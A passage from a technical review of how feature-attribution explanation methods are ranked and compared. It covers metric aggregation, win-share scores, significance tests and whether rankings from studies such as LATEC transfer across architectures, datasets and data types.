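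The metrics disagree partly because a method can score better on a metric that works in a similar way. Occlusion covers whole regions of an image. It ranks third on region perturbation, which does the same, but 16th on pixel flipping and 15th on deletion, which work in much finer steps. Disagreement is also expected between ROAD and deletion tests, because ROAD was designed to correct a flaw in them. The two correlate negatively in LATEC, so averaging their scores mixes a flawed measurement with its correction.

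*DocXEval* found a similar split on models that process documents, where two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the other metrics. The correlations among its three complexity metrics were only about 0.54 to 0.66, so the close agreement on complexity in LATEC does not hold for every kind of data.

The standard deviation of the ranks shows when the mean rank is misleading. Integrated Gradients has a mean robustness rank of 8.3 on images, but on each metric it ranks either first or between 11th and 13th.

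The mean rank also depends on how many near-duplicate metrics the set contains. Expected Gradients leads on robustness with a mean rank of 4.2, ahead of the plain gradient with 5.5. Three of the six ranks in its mean come from the relative stability metrics, which order the methods almost identically. With only one of those three (relative output stability), Expected Gradients still leads, but its mean rank worsens to 5.75, and guided backpropagation is second with 6.25.

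### Counting wins and fitting a score

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares eight methods on faithfulness, using 13 combinations of a network and an image dataset. Because rankings differed between settings, each combination provides two cases, one in which the most important pixels are removed first and one in which the least important are removed first. The paper ranks the methods within each case and then counts how often each method beats each of the others.

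Suppose method A beats method B in 18 of the 26 cases. The share of wins is p = 0.69, and its log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(18/8) = 0.81

Each method m then gets a score κₘ such that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds for that pair:

κ_A − κ_B = 0.81

Eight methods form 28 pairs, giving 28 equations that rarely have an exact common solution. The standard approach is least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. If every pair has a result and the scores sum to zero, each method's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of methods. For example, if A beats B in 18 cases, B beats C in 18, and A beats C in 22, the log-odds are 0.81, 0.81 and 1.70. A's score is then (0.81 + 1.70)/3 = 0.84, B's is 0 and C's is −0.84.

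| Method | Score in Duan and colleagues' leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap between two methods' scores in this table corresponds to a share of wins. The gap of 0.25 between the first two methods means the first wins 56% of the time, or in about 15 of 26 cases, so it is barely ahead. A score's sign shows only whether a method did better or worse than the average of these eight, although Duan and colleagues describe positive scores as superior performance.

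The formula has no finite solution when one method always wins. With 26 wins and no losses, for example, the odds are 26/0. An evaluator can add half a win to each side, which gives ln(26.5/0.5) = 3.97, or cap the winning method's share at 99.9%, which gives 6.91.

The rule for complete defeats probably affected the published leaderboard. The worst record a method can have against a rival without losing every case is one win in 26, which gives log-odds of −3.22. A method with that record against all seven rivals would have a least-squares score of 7 × (−3.22)/8 = −2.82. Deconvolution's score is lower, at −3.97. If the leaderboard uses least squares and natural logarithms, as the scores' total of zero suggests, then at least one method beat deconvolution in all 26 cases, and deconvolution's score depends on the rule for such defeats.

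The choice of rule can even decide which method ranks first. Suppose gradient times input beat deconvolution in all 26 cases and Integrated Gradients did so in 25. With the cap, that one extra win adds (6.91 − 3.22)/8 = 0.46 to the gap between them, which is more than the whole gap in the table. With half a win added to each side, the extra win adds only 0.14. An evaluator should therefore state the rule and check whether a different one changes the ranking.

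Like ranks, win shares don't reflect how large each win was. They also give every case the same weight, so a dataset paired with more networks counts more. Ten of Duan and colleagues' 26 cases use satellite images, while only four use photographs of places.

### When the criteria conflict

Neither scheme determines how much faithfulness to give up for more robustness. The table shows mean ranks from LATEC's image results for six of the 17 methods.

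| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (low is simple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |

Expected Gradients ranks near the top on faithfulness and robustness but last on complexity, while LRP ranks first on complexity but is weak on the other two.

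#### Weighted sums

A weighted sum always produces a winner, but the weights choose it. Suppose faithfulness and robustness share equally whatever weight complexity does not get.

| Weight of complexity | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|
| Below 11% | Expected Gradients |
| 11% to 30% | DeepLIFT SHAP |
| 30% to 77% | DeepLIFT |
| Above 77% | LRP |

Weighting the three criteria equally ranks DeepLIFT first, largely because of complexity metrics that Klein and colleagues themselves distrust on large images, so equal weights are less neutral than they look.

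Weighted sums also let a strength on one criterion make up for a failure on another. Suppose a fixed explanation, which ignores the model, were added to LATEC's 17 methods, and it came first on every robustness and complexity metric and last on every faithfulness metric. Its mean rank over the three criteria would be (18 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6.7. It would rank first overall, ahead of DeepLIFT, which would drop one place on both robustness and complexity and have a mean rank of 6.9.

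Rewarding low complexity for its own sake can favour damaged explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared intact explanations with degraded versions on 13 datasets. The intact explanation got the better complexity score only 32% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Added noise tends to inflate the importance of some feature by chance, which concentrates the importance and improves the score.

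#### Minimum thresholds

A threshold prevents a good result on one criterion from making up for a poor result on another. An evaluator might require a mean rank of 8 or better on faithfulness and robustness and then choose the simplest method that qualifies, which is DeepLIFT SHAP. With a limit of 10, the choice would be DeepLIFT. Any threshold treats a method that narrowly misses it the same as one that misses it by a wide margin, and whether a method meets a threshold on ranks also depends on which other methods are compared. A threshold on the scores themselves, such as requiring a method to be clearly more faithful than random scores, is easier to defend.

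#### Methods that no other beats on every criterion

The evaluator can also list the Pareto front, the methods that no other method beats on all three criteria. DeepLIFT beats LIME on all three, and DeepLIFT SHAP beats Kernel SHAP, so LIME and Kernel SHAP drop out and the table's other four methods remain. This approach needs no weights, but it does not choose among those four, and with more criteria almost every method stays on the front. The fixed explanation would stay on it too, since nothing beats it on robustness.

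The safest order is to apply a faithfulness threshold first, list the unbeaten methods among those that remain, and then choose between them based on the intended use. A high weight on complexity is easier to justify for a lender with room for four reasons on a refusal notice than for an engineer looking for faults in a model.

### Combining explanations instead of choosing one

Bhatt and colleagues proposed separate procedures for merging explanations to lower sensitivity and to lower complexity. They gave none for faithfulness, which they describe as hard to define formally and even harder to aggregate.

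Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA) aims to lower sensitivity by explaining an input through its neighbours. It finds the nearest training cases, calculates SHAP values for each, and averages them, giving closer cases more weight. The tests used census data (Adult), flower measurements (Iris) and hospital records (MIMIC).

| Measure | Adult, SHAP | Adult, AVA | Iris, SHAP | Iris, AVA | MIMIC, SHAP | MIMIC, AVA |
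|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Entropy | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 2.33 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity fell on all three datasets, though the maximum hardly changed on Iris. Complexity rose on the hospital records, from the equivalent of about 10 equally important features to about 14, out of 17. Bhatt and colleagues did not report AVA's faithfulness, which is the criterion most at risk because AVA, like smoothing, averages over neighbouring inputs. In the bank example, smoothing made Ana's explanation less accurate for small changes.

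To lower complexity, one procedure finds the lowest-entropy mixture of each pair of explanations, then repeats this with the resulting mixtures. For one handwritten digit, the simplest single method had an entropy of 3.69, equivalent to 40 equally important pixels, while the merged explanation had an entropy of 3.21, equivalent to 25.

Such a mixture can be simpler, meaning lower in entropy, than both of the explanations it combines only if they give some feature opposite signs. For example, if one method gives two features the scores (0.6, 0.4) and another gives (0.6, −0.4), their average is (0.6, 0), which has an entropy of 0. The average looks simple because the second feature's scores cancel out, but a reader would probably want to know that the methods gave it opposite signs.

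Bhatt and colleagues optimised one criterion at a time. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explains a prediction with a rule, using all three criteria at once. For each input, they score the three explanations and weight each one by

distance from the worst values / (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

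where the best and worst values are those found on each metric. They then add up the weighted feature rankings. The table shows average ranks for ten applicants in a German credit dataset.

| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The combined explanation came first or second on complexity in all five datasets tested, but SHAP was always more stable. The combination was meant never to come last on any criterion, but on another credit dataset it tied for last on faithfulness.

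The complexity result is the weakest. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate complexity from the ranks of the features alone. Any strict ordering of d features has the ranks 1 to d, so their formula gives the same complexity to every explanation without ties. The result also depends on how they merge the rankings. In a test with five German applicants, switching from a weighted sum to a voting rule moved the combined explanation's average complexity rank from 1.4 to 4.0, last of the four.

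### Which significance tests fit

A significance test measures how easily chance could explain a difference between two methods, and the result depends on what counts as one observation. Demšar counts each dataset as one observation, however many inputs it contains, when a claim should extend to new datasets. Chatterjee and colleagues ran their tests on five or ten inputs per dataset, so their results apply to other inputs for the same model and not to credit data in general.

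#### Two methods on the same cases

Both methods face the same cases, so the test should use the difference within each case. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's in every case.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the cases that each method won, and split the ranks of ties evenly.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values.

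In Demšar's example, two versions of a decision-tree program ran on 14 datasets. One version won ten, lost two and tied two. The rank sums were 93 and 12. Because 12 is below the critical value of 21, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.057 for the same data because it ignores how small the two losses were.

#### Many methods

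With more than two methods, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether any differences exist at all. For k methods ranked on N cases, with mean ranks Rⱼ, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4)

If it is significant, the Nemenyi test considers two methods different when their mean ranks are further apart than

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

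where q depends on k and the significance level. *MARS* (2026), which develops an alternative, notes that this test often misses real differences when datasets are few. LATEC ran 14 methods on all nine image cases, for which the critical difference at the 5% level is 6.6 places out of 14.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, raise the more basic objection that the result of comparing two methods depends on which others are included, as it did for P and Q. In one of their examples, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, but adding three other methods makes the difference between them significant. They also compared two real classifiers on 54 datasets, alongside each of the ten possible pairs drawn from five others. The difference was significant with seven of those pairs. A researcher could exploit this by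 entering several weak variants of a new method, which push a rival down the ranking on datasets where the new method wins.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend the signed-rank test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) argues that this procedure can still be manipulated, because the correction depends on which methods are compared. It proposes a matrix that reports each pair separately.

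Correcting for multiple comparisons makes significance hard to reach when cases are few. Seventeen methods form 136 pairs, so at the 5% level about seven would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/136 = 0.00037. With nine cases, the smallest possible p-value of a two-sided signed-rank test is 2/2⁹ = 0.0039, so no pair could pass even if one method won every case. At least 13 cases are needed. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs, but choosing a few pairs in advance helps more. With nine cases, an evaluator can test up to 12 pairs and still be able to find a significant difference.

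Klein and colleagues instead treated each metric's rank as one observation. For each criterion, they compared two methods' ranks with the Mann-Whitney test, which assumes the two sets of ranks are independent, although they come from the same metrics. They warn that the test has limited power. For complexity, it cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because with three metrics the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 0.1. Even comparing LRP, ranked 1 on all three metrics, with Expected Gradients, ranked 17 on all three, gives a p-value of 0.1.

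#### Cases that are not independent

These tests assume independent cases, but three models trained on the same dataset share its peculiarities. Duan and colleagues' 26 cases come from only four datasets. A cautious evaluator would average each method's scores over the models within a dataset, then test across datasets. LATEC would then have only three observations per data type, too few for any of these tests. Pereira and colleagues' tabular benchmark would still have 32 observations and only three pairs of methods to compare, so it could support a proper test.

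## Whether rankings hold across models, datasets and data types

Two large studies of images seem to disagree on whether a ranking of explanation methods from one model and dataset holds for others. Duan and colleagues conclude that rankings diverge between models and between datasets. Klein and colleagues conclude from LATEC that rankings typically carry over to other models and datasets if the type of data stays the same.

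### The two results

Duan and colleagues tested consistency on three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) and three datasets (satellite images, photographs of food, and ImageNet). Each comparison changes only the network or only the dataset. Comparing the three pairs of networks on each of the three datasets, under two orders of removing pixels, gives 18 comparisons between networks, and there are likewise 18 between datasets. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong and one between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate.

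| What changed | Strong correlations between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order (most or least important pixels first) | 0 of 9 |

Both strong results between networks come from ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on food, one for each removal order. Some methods' ranks changed a lot with the network or dataset. With the most important pixels removed first, LRP came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with the other two networks. Guided backpropagation did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last with the same network on food.

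Counting only strong correlations may understate how consistent the rankings are. With eight methods, rho drops to 0.76 if the top method falls to fifth and the others keep their order. However, the choice of methods made agreement more likely, because the published leaderboard implies that deconvolution loses to the next-worst method about 95% of the time. If one of eight methods always comes last and the other seven are in random order, rho averages 0.33, compared with 0 if all eight are in random order.

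Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, the test that replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates, and found no strong correlation among four cases. This was a harder test because the cases paired ResNet-18 on satellite images with Inception-v4 on food, so most comparisons changed both the network and the dataset.

Rankings did hold within a single training run. For ResNet-18 on satellite images, the order after 200 passes through the data differed only slightly from the orders after 100 and 150 passes, and a little more from the order after 50. This comparison doesn't show whether the order would hold in a second training run with another random seed. The order may also differ very early in training, since Kiourti and colleagues found that sensitivity rankings differed between well-trained networks and networks stopped after one or two passes.

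In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found only minor differences in average rank between datasets of the same data type. Most methods' ranks also changed little between architectures, but those of class activation maps and LRP changed much more. Guided backpropagation's rank also changed between the two convolutional networks on images and volumes, as did Expected Gradients' rank between architectures on point clouds.

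### How far the results can be reconciled

The two studies compare different things. Duan and colleagues compare single cases on one kind of faithfulness test, while LATEC averages over datasets and 11 faithfulness metrics before comparing. Averages can agree perfectly even when the order reverses in every single case, as in this invented example of ranks:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
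| Network X, method A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Network X, method B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network Y, method A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Network Y, method B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The order of A and B reverses on each dataset between network X and network Y, even though the last column alone shows A beating B on both networks.

Averaging also cancels noise. Suppose any two single cases correlate at r. The averages of two separate groups of k cases then correlate at about

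k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5 and three cases in each group, this gives 0.75, so single cases could fall well short of Duan's threshold even when LATEC's averages look stable.

LATEC's faithfulness rankings for images would not count as strongly consistent by Duan's definition. Spearman's rho between the convolutional networks and the transformer is 0.72, calculated from the ranks in LATEC's appendix for the 14 methods that run on both. Part of that agreement comes from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which rank near the bottom on both. Between the same architectures, rho is 0.60 for the six methods that both studies include: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and LRP.

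The two studies share six methods, so their rankings can also be compared directly. Among these six, gradient times input ranks first and guided backpropagation last on Duan's leaderboard. On LATEC's convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients ranks first and guided backpropagation third. The rank correlation (rho) between the two orders is 0.35, and about a quarter of random orders would agree at least that well.

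The studies still disagree about convolutional networks. LATEC found rankings more alike between its two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a transformer, at least on images and volumes. Duan and colleagues used only convolutional networks and still found little consistency. The choice of metric is a likely cause, because in their study reversing the removal order prevented a strong correlation even with the same network and dataset. A metric this sensitive to removal order is unlikely to rank methods the same way across different networks or datasets.

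The average faithfulness ranking on one network thus predicts the average ranking on another reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably predict the ranking on a particular network and dataset.

### Robustness and complexity between architectures

Duan and colleagues measured neither robustness nor complexity. Klein and colleagues report correlations between architectures only for faithfulness, but LATEC's appendix lists the ranks for faithfulness, robustness and complexity separately for the convolutional networks and the transformers. The values below are Spearman's rho between the two sets of ranks, for the methods that run on both architectures.

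| Data type | Shared methods | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 14 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Volumes | 14 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Point clouds | 11 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The low rho for robustness on images comes mainly from the two exceptions that Klein and colleagues name. Among the 14 shared methods, LRP drops from a tie for first on the convolutional networks to 11th on the transformer. Grad-CAM falls from the same tie to a tie for ninth, and its variant Grad-CAM++ falls from a tie for fourth to a tie for 12th. Without LRP and the three class activation methods, rho rises to 0.90. LRP's explanations of point clouds are the simplest on the convolutional networks but rank tenth of 11 on the transformer. Leaving LRP out raises rho for complexity from 0.50 to 0.88.

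LRP's fall is weak evidence that one method behaves differently on two architectures, because LATEC in effect tested two methods under one name. The propagation rules that Klein and colleagues used for convolutional networks do not work properly on transformers, so they used a different rule there. For transformers, they recommend LRP Attention instead, which uses the relevance scores to filter the attention weights. Class activation maps also needed changes, because they depend on what the network stores in one late layer, and this differs between architectures. On transformers, Klein and colleagues used the absolute values of the activations because the maps would otherwise often be empty.

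For the other methods, these results suggest that robustness and complexity rankings hold across architectures about as well as faithfulness rankings do. The evidence is thin, though, because every value in the table depends on a single transformer and three datasets. All three volume datasets come from one collection of small medical scans, so they are only a mild test of whether rankings transfer between datasets. The robustness ranks are also averages over metrics that contradict each other, so a stable average could hide reversals on individual metrics.

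In the 2026 benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, which used tabular data, the three methods also kept the same order on complexity in every accuracy band. Their order on robustness was less consistent.

### From one data type to another

Klein and colleagues found that method rankings differed substantially between images, volumes and point clouds. They describe robustness as more consistent across data types than faithfulness and complexity. Correlations in the same appendix support this for faithfulness but not for complexity.

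| Architecture | Data types compared | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Images and volumes | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional | Images and point clouds | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Convolutional | Volumes and point clouds | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | Images and volumes | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | Images and point clouds | −0.18 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
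| Transformer | Volumes and point clouds | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Faithfulness rankings on images do not predict those on point clouds, and may be slightly misleading. LIME, for example, is last or tied for last in faithfulness on images, but second or tied for second on point clouds. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for images and volumes, where both methods depend on a suitable division of the input into patches. They also advise against class activation maps for volumes, where the maps are coarser and less focused. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM is third in faithfulness for images and last for volumes.

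In LATEC, Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations, partly because it depends little on the type of data. However, its high ranking does not always hold. On images, it ranks first in faithfulness with both kinds of architecture, but on point clouds with convolutional networks, it ranks last of 11 methods in faithfulness and tenth in robustness.

Complexity rankings may transfer better because complexity depends heavily on the form of an explanation. For instance, multiplying the gradient by the input produces near-zero scores for both coordinates and pixels, almost regardless of what the model has learned.

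Changing the data type also changes the methods and metrics, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of the data. In LATEC, LIME scores patches of an image but single points of a point cloud, and uses a different kind of regression for each. The deletion test blackens pixels in an image, but in a point cloud it moves points to the centre of the object, because removing them would change the size of the input.

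In the combined table, three faithfulness metrics produce identical rankings of all 17 methods for volumes, and these mostly follow the order in which the paper lists the methods. The ranking for entropy is almost exactly the reverse. Software that sorted undefined or tied scores by their position in a list would produce this pattern. Klein and colleagues mention that storing the maps with too little numerical precision led to empty maps and undefined scores, but they don't connect this with the table. Until somebody checks the published scores, the faithfulness and complexity results for volumes are less reliable than those for images.

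### When the method determines which model looks stable

The same interaction between models and methods appears when researchers rank models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measures how much explanations change during training. This differs from the usual sense of robustness because the input stays the same while the model changes.

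They took three networks that had already learned to classify everyday photographs and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. For the first ten passes through the data, they trained only the new final part of each network. For the next ten, they also adjusted earlier layers, which is known as fine-tuning. They used two class activation methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to explain the networks' classifications of the same X-rays after passes 8 and 19. To keep corrected mistakes from affecting the result, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

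Their main measure is overlap. They scale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, mark the area above 0.2, and divide the area marked in both heatmaps by the area marked in either. They also measure the correlation between the two heatmaps. Higher values on either measure mean less change.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
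| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3's explanations changed least under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201's changed least under Grad-CAM++. This is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe, since ResNet50V2 came last both times. The gap under Grad-CAM++ is also modest, at 0.047, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the overlap for individual images. InceptionV3's overlap dropped much more for some diseases. On COVID-19 images, it fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

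The choice of measure matters even more here than the choice of method. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation under both methods. The size of the marked areas may partly explain this. Two unrelated areas that each cover a share p of the image overlap by p/(2 − p) on average, which is 0.33 when each covers half the image and 0.67 when each covers 80%. A network with spread-out heatmaps can therefore have high overlap even if the pattern inside them changes, as InceptionV3's low correlation under LayerCAM suggests.

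The table also compares the two methods. By overlap, LayerCAM's explanations changed less than Grad-CAM++'s on each of the three networks, so this ranking holds across all three. By correlation, LayerCAM did better only on DenseNet201.

### Tables and climate data

Studies that cover many datasets don't necessarily test whether a ranking of explanation tools holds across them. In *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained 82 tree-based models on 41 datasets and used six tools to rank each model's features by importance. They calculated Spearman's rho between the tools' feature rankings and grouped the datasets by properties such as size and the share of numeric columns. On one dataset that they picked at random, most pairs of tools agreed weakly or not at all. This design measures only agreement between tools, so it can show whether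 one tool can replace another, but not which is more robust or gives simpler explanations.

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) tested whether rankings transfer between two networks in climate science. Each network received a map of one year's average temperatures and had to identify the decade. The maps came from forty climate-model simulations of the Earth from 1920 to 2080, with slightly different starting conditions. One network was fully connected and treated the map as a list of 13,680 values, while the other was a small convolutional network that kept the map's layout. The researchers expressed each explanation method's results as an improvement over random explanations.

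Some broad differences between families of methods held for both networks. Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient times input did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity. The plain gradient and three smoothed versions of it matched them on robustness but were less faithful and more complex. Within these groups, results for robustness and complexity still depended on the network. Bommer and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for each research task.

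Comparing the climate results with LATEC suggests that only the complexity rankings carry over. On LATEC's images, as on the temperature maps, Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient times input gave much simpler explanations than the plain gradient. But LRP, which was among the more faithful methods on the temperature maps, was among the least faithful on LATEC's images.

### Language models

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) reports the same robustness ranking in all ten combinations of model and dataset. From most to least robust, the six methods were attention, LIME, Grad-CAM, SHAP, gradient times input and LRP. The study applied them to five language models, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion. The models classified film reviews and tweets by sentiment. To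 measure robustness, the researchers masked, removed or replaced words and averaged the change in each word's importance score.

Such perfect agreement is suspicious because the metric does not normalise the scores, which favours methods with small scores. If the attention scores for a 250-word review add up to 1, the average word scores 0.004, and the average change cannot exceed 0.008 even if all the attention moves to different words. The metric's values for attention on film reviews ranged from 0.0020 to 0.0073, so the largest would mean that the explanation had changed almost completely. For a 15-word tweet, the limit is 0.13, so values of 0.0014 to 0.0051 suggest stable explanations. Normalising the scores first would show how much of the ranking depends on scale.

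Rankings on the study's other measures transferred less well. One measure compares the explanations with three experts' rankings of the important words in 100 texts per dataset. On film reviews, LRP came second for TinyBERT and fifth for DeBERTa, and rho between the two models' rankings is 0.37. LIME agreed best with the experts in nine of the ten model-dataset combinations, but came third for BERT-base on tweets. The study didn't measure complexity.

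*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, reports the same constant order for robustness, with Integrated Gradients between SHAP and LRP. It uses the same models and datasets, and its scores for the four methods in both papers are identical, so it doesn't independently confirm the first result.

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) studied dementia diagnosis in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*. They turned patient records into text and trained a language model, ModernBERT, on records from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study. They then applied the model without further training to BrainLat, a collection of records from Latin America. Its accuracy at separating patients from healthy people fell from 72% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected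 from guessing.

The researchers compared existing attribution methods with new ones that learn to combine them. They measured sparseness, relative input stability and relative output stability, and reported that the methods ranked in the same order on the new data. Their results for separating patients from healthy people support this, but their results for three diagnostic groups include exceptions. The table shows relative input stability for healthy people in the three-group task, where lower values mean more stable explanations. One of the two new methods adds a constraint on how the explanations vary between patients.

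| Method | ADNI | BrainLat |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.55 | 5.75 |
| New method with added constraint | 5.11 | 5.55 |
| Gradient times activation | 5.62 | 6.12 |

The new method was by far the most stable on ADNI, but on BrainLat it lost nearly all of its advantage and fell slightly behind the constrained version. The sparseness ranking depended on the diagnosis. Gradient times activation gave the sparsest explanations of the three methods for one group of patients in each dataset, but the least sparse for healthy people in both.

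The researchers trained the new methods to do well on these same metrics, so their lead over the existing methods is not independent evidence. Several existing gradient-based methods had nearly identical stability scores in every setting, so their stability ranking means little. The study covers only one language model.

All the language models in these studies classify text. A chatbot writes its answer one piece at a time, so an evaluator first has to decide which part of the answer to explain. That choice could change the ranking of explanation methods, and results for classifiers don't show how.

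### A test for transfer

An evaluator can test whether a recommended method suits new models or datasets by checking the recommendation on ones that were not used to make it, just as predictive models are tested on held-out data.

1. Set aside whole datasets and whole models before computing any scores. New inputs from a familiar dataset are not enough. Choose the metrics, the settings and the rule for combining scores on the remaining cases, then leave them unchanged.
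2. Score the methods on the held-out cases in separate blocks, because an overall result can't show whether a new model or new data caused a change.

| | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar models | Source of the original ranking | Transfer to new data |
| Held-out models | Transfer to new models | Transfer to both |

3. Measure how well each ranking agrees with itself. Score the same model and dataset again with fresh inputs and new random seeds, and calculate rho between the two rankings. Suppose this gives 0.80 for the original case and 0.75 for the held-out one, and rho between the two cases is 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by √(0.80 × 0.75) gives about 0.77, a rough estimate of the agreement without sampling noise.
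4. Report a rank correlation for each criterion and each held-out case, including the lowest, and one for each metric if the metrics of a criterion disagree.
5. Recalculate the correlations without methods that come last everywhere, since these raise the agreement without helping anyone choose among the better methods. Do the same for methods whose implementation changed between cases, such as LRP in LATEC.
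6. Check where the recommended method ends up. On LATEC's images, Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP tie for the most robust method on the convolutional networks. On the transformer, Expected Gradients still ties for first of 17, but Grad-CAM ties for 12th and LRP is 14th. An evaluator who had picked one of the three at random would have had a two-in-three chance of a bad choice.
7. List the pairs of methods whose order reverses, with the model and dataset, and leave out pairs whose difference is within the noise from step 3.

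The table shows what such a list could look like for LATEC. It compares the convolutional networks with the transformer and gives the ranks of the first and second method in each pair. The published ranks don't show how large the noise is, so the last step might rule out some of these reversals.

| Criterion and data | Pair of methods | Ranks, convolutional | Ranks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
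| Robustness, images | LRP and Integrated Gradients | 2 and 8 | 14 and 5 |
| Robustness, images | Grad-CAM and gradient times input | 2 and 11.5 | 12.5 and 7.5 |
| Faithfulness, images | Grad-CAM++ and guided backpropagation | 4 and 8.5 | 14 and 5 |
| Complexity, point clouds | LRP and Integrated Gradients | 1 and 4 | 10.5 and 2 |
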